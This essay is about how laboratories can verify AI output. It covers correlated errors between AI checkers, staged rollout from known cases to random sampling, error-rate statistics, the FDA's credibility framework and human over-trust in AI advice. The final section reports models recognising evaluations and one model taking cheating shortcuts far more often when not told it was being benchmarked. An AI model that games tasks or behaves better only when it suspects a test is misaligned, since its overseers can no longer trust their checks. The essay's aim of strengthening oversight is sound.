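A laboratory with too few people to check its AI results may use a second AI model to check them. This is a good independent check only if the two models make different mistakes, an assumption that failed for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. Recent measurements suggest it often fails for AI models too.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. Kohli used a standard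 formula to convert this into a number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 99.99 per cent. Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people didn't always agree either.

Mathematics problems leave less room for interpretation. Chen (2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition problems (5.2 per cent), so choosing among their answers could not have given a correct one for any of those 17. But a program marked the answers, so an error in the answer key would also have looked like a failure of all 67 models.

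In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For nearly every question, at least one model chose the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

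Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since overtaken, but better models won't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Models from the same developer also shared more errors, which suggests choosing a checker from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this idea with 15 models that judged whether statements were true. With one method of reading the models' internal signals, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. That share ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across pairs, so a checker's accuracy can matter more than who developed it.

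Gorbett and colleagues also give the formula that connects the two. If one checker misses a share p₁ of errors, another misses p₂, and r is the correlation between their misses, then both miss

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers that each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Correlation between misses | Both checkers miss | Errors that pass, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
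| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 (average for models' answers in Gorbett and colleagues) | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.39 (average in Kohli) | 4.5% | 45 |
| 0.44 (the second misses half of what the first missed) | 5% | 50 |
| 1 (the second misses everything the first missed) | 10% | 100 |

The measured correlations come from tests in which the models were often wrong much more than 10 per cent of the time, so the correlations are only a rough guide to what a laboratory should expect. At those correlations, a second model would catch more than half of the errors the first one missed. But a laboratory that assumed the two models' errors were independent would expect 10 errors in 1,000 results to pass and might get 30 to 50. It could probably do better with a different kind of check, such as a measurement or a person who hasn't seen the answer.

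### From known cases to samples

The early practices suggest four stages and a rule for going back.

| Stage | Earlier practice | Evidence that permits the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases | Aberdeen's sample runs | Correct results, over several runs each, on unpublished cases of every kind that the work involves |
| Silent parallel running | Scoring computer and manual weather maps for the same days | Results at least as good as the established method's, with rare and difficult cases scored separately |
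| Use, with every result checked | Duplicate calculation in computing offices | 300 results without a serious error, from checkers who have shown that they can find errors |
| Use, with random samples checked | Short fault tests every few hours while ENIAC worked on a problem | None, because the sampling continues for as long as the use does |
| Return to checking every result after a change | A new sample run for each new problem at Aberdeen | The same evidence that permitted sampling before |

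The known cases have to be unpublished, like those Epoch AI and Kirgis's group used, because a model may have learned published answers during training. A laboratory should also include every type of case, just as ENIAC's programmers wrote test runs for every branch of a program.

Silent running comes next because success on old cases may not carry over to new ones, as the kidney model for infants showed. Hospitals have good reason to hide a new system's output, although the American weather services did not hide their computer's maps from forecasters in 1955. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a trial in Britain's National Health Service in which radiologists could not see the AI system's results. Because the trial didn't affect any patient's care, the hospitals could approve it as an evaluation of their existing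 service.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that, before a system leaves this stage, developers must also test it on deliberately difficult images, such as scans badly distorted by metal implants. Ordinary live cases might include very few of these. There is still no standard way to run a silent trial, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, so a laboratory has to set its own pass mark. It should do this before it sees the results, when it is less tempted to choose a mark the system has already reached.

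Some work has no established method to run beside the AI system, for example when nobody has answered the research question before. The laboratory then has to go straight from testing the system on known cases to checking every result, and should expect to find more errors at that stage.

At this stage, checking every result may take as long as doing the work without AI. But the laboratory gains a record of how the system fails in real use, including failures caused by unclear requests or unusual data. Staff should write down each error and which check found it. If only one expert noticed a mistake, and only by chance, the other checks may miss similar mistakes.

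When the laboratory moves to checking only samples, it has to choose them at random. The last result on a page from Babbage's engine depended on the earlier ones, so if it was correct, that was evidence that the rest were right. AI results don't usually depend on one another, so a correct result at the end of a batch is not evidence for the others.

The rule for going back to an earlier stage applies to a new model, a new task, new instructions or a new source of data. The mistake behind Gemini 5's missed target had gone unnoticed on earlier flights. New data can make results worse even when the model stays the same, as ECMWF found when new analyses made the AIFS's forecasts worse. A laboratory that uses an outside company's model should record the version behind each result, and can rerun its known cases to check for unannounced changes.

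### What 300 correct results prove

If a laboratory checks 300 random results from an AI system and finds no errors, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system's error rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance that all 300 would be correct would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent. When a check finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of results checked, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 correct results. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

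The calculation assumes that the check catches every error. If checkers miss 10 per cent of errors, the limit rises from 1 to 1.1 per cent, and if they miss half, it rises to 2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that future work will resemble the sample, so 300 correct analyses of routine experiments are weak evidence about an unusual one. The 300 results that allow the laboratory to start sampling are also weaker evidence than a random sample, because they come from its first weeks with the system.

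Suppose a laboratory receives 1,000 results a week and needs an hour to check each one. Checking everything takes 25 people working 40 hours a week. Checking a random 5 per cent takes 50 hours a week, and collecting 300 samples takes six weeks. If an unnoticed change then raises the error rate to 5 per cent, a week's sample has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one error. But by the end of that week, the laboratory may have used nearly 50 wrong results. It needs to track where each result went so that it can withdraw the wrong ones.

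### Rare disasters and the FDA's framework

Sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. If a system makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 results, a random sample of 300 has a 97 per cent chance of containing none. Larger samples help, but Butler and Finelli showed, for critical software, that some failure rates are too low to establish with any practical test.

A laboratory can deliberately look for rare errors. ENIAC's staff ran the machine above its normal speed to expose weak tubes, and TRW's engineers set off alarms in Apollo's guidance program. A laboratory can also sort results by the harm an error would do and check every result where an error would be dangerous, however good the average record is. Some uses should never reach the stage where only a sample of results is checked. For others, a separate safeguard may limit the damage from a single wrong result, as the Perseverance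 rover's own obstacle detection does on Mars. Even with these measures, the laboratory may still miss some dangerous cases because nobody thought of them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also relates the evidence it wants to the possible harm. Companies increasingly use AI to produce information about whether a drug is safe and effective. In January 2025 the agency recommended a way to assess such models in a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *FDA issues detailed guidance for biopharma industry*, describes a process of seven steps. The company:

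1. states the question that the model will help to answer;
2. defines the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role in answering that question;
3. assesses the risk;
4. plans how to test whether the output is credible;
5. carries out the plan;
6. documents the results;
7. decides whether the model is adequate for that use.

The risk of using a model depends on how much a decision relies on it and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Suppose a company wants a model to predict which people in a drug trial can safely go home after a dose. Sending the wrong person home could be fatal at any stage, but reliance on the model increases from one stage to the next. In a silent trial, no decision relies on the model. Reliance is limited when a doctor independently assesses every patient, and much greater when a doctor assesses only one in twenty. The risk therefore rises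 with each stage, so each stage should require more evidence than the last.

The FDA's framework helps a company decide how much evidence it needs, while the staged scheme gives an order for collecting it. Both apply to one particular use, so evidence from the drug trial would not justify using the same model to read X-rays. The framework ends with a single decision about adequacy, which might hide a weakness that the separate scores in NASA-STD-7009 make easier to see.

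### Checkers who stop checking

The third stage depends on people noticing errors, but experiments show that they often accept wrong answers from a machine. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants could decline to answer and most of the AI's advice was wrong. When accuracy earned no reward, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Some evidently gave up answers they knew or could have worked out. When participants earned money for accuracy, they relied on the AI less and overruled it more often.

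Training may not be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive advice with serious errors planted in it, and this group scored significantly lower than those who received correct advice. Since all 44 had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether the course helped.

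*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. An AI system that has passed two stages of testing also has a record of success, so the people checking its results may be just as ready to believe them.

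The most direct remedy is for checkers to work out their own answer before they see the AI's, as Wescoff and Lichterman calculated a trajectory before ENIAC was ready to run it. If a laboratory lacks the resources to do this for every result, it can do it for some. It can also reward people for finding errors and make corrections easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, in which people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

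A laboratory can estimate how many errors its checkers miss by planting some among the results. If the checkers find 18 of 20 planted errors, they are missing about 10 per cent, and the laboratory can allow for that when it decides how far to trust a sample in which they found no errors. The planted errors have to be as plausible as the AI's own, or the checkers will seem better than they are. The laboratory must also remove any planted errors the checkers missed before anyone uses the results.

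People may lose the skill of checking as well as the habit. Snellman feared this for weather forecasters who stopped studying the observations, and the risk grows once a laboratory checks only samples. After a change of model, the laboratory may have to check everything again and may find that few of its staff still can. The experiments on over-trust don't show how quickly the skill fades, because they did not follow people for years. A laboratory can maintain the skill by giving its staff some complete problems to solve without AI. Regular tests with planted errors would show whether this works. If the share of errors that checkers found fell from 90 to 50 per cent, the laboratory would need about 540 clean results to support the same conclusion as 300 did before.

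### Models that recognise a test

Unlike ENIAC's tubes, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

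That figure alone doesn't show that the model acted differently, but a small experiment by peralice found that a related model did. In a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1. The experiment took only a few days and peralice calls the results tentative, but a laboratory that relied on a test the model had been told was a benchmark could underestimate the rate of shortcuts by a factor of about five.

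Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models at OpenAI all did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured changed the results, in opposite directions depending on whether the statement was true. So a laboratory can't correct its test scores by assuming that real behaviour will be worse.

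A laboratory can make the tests harder to distinguish from real work. In a silent trial, the AI system receives the same live cases as the people working beside it, although it might still detect the trial if, for instance, it couldn't access instruments it normally controls. Random sampling gives better protection if the laboratory chooses the samples after the system has finished, because the system then has no information about which results people will check and can't work more carefully on those alone.
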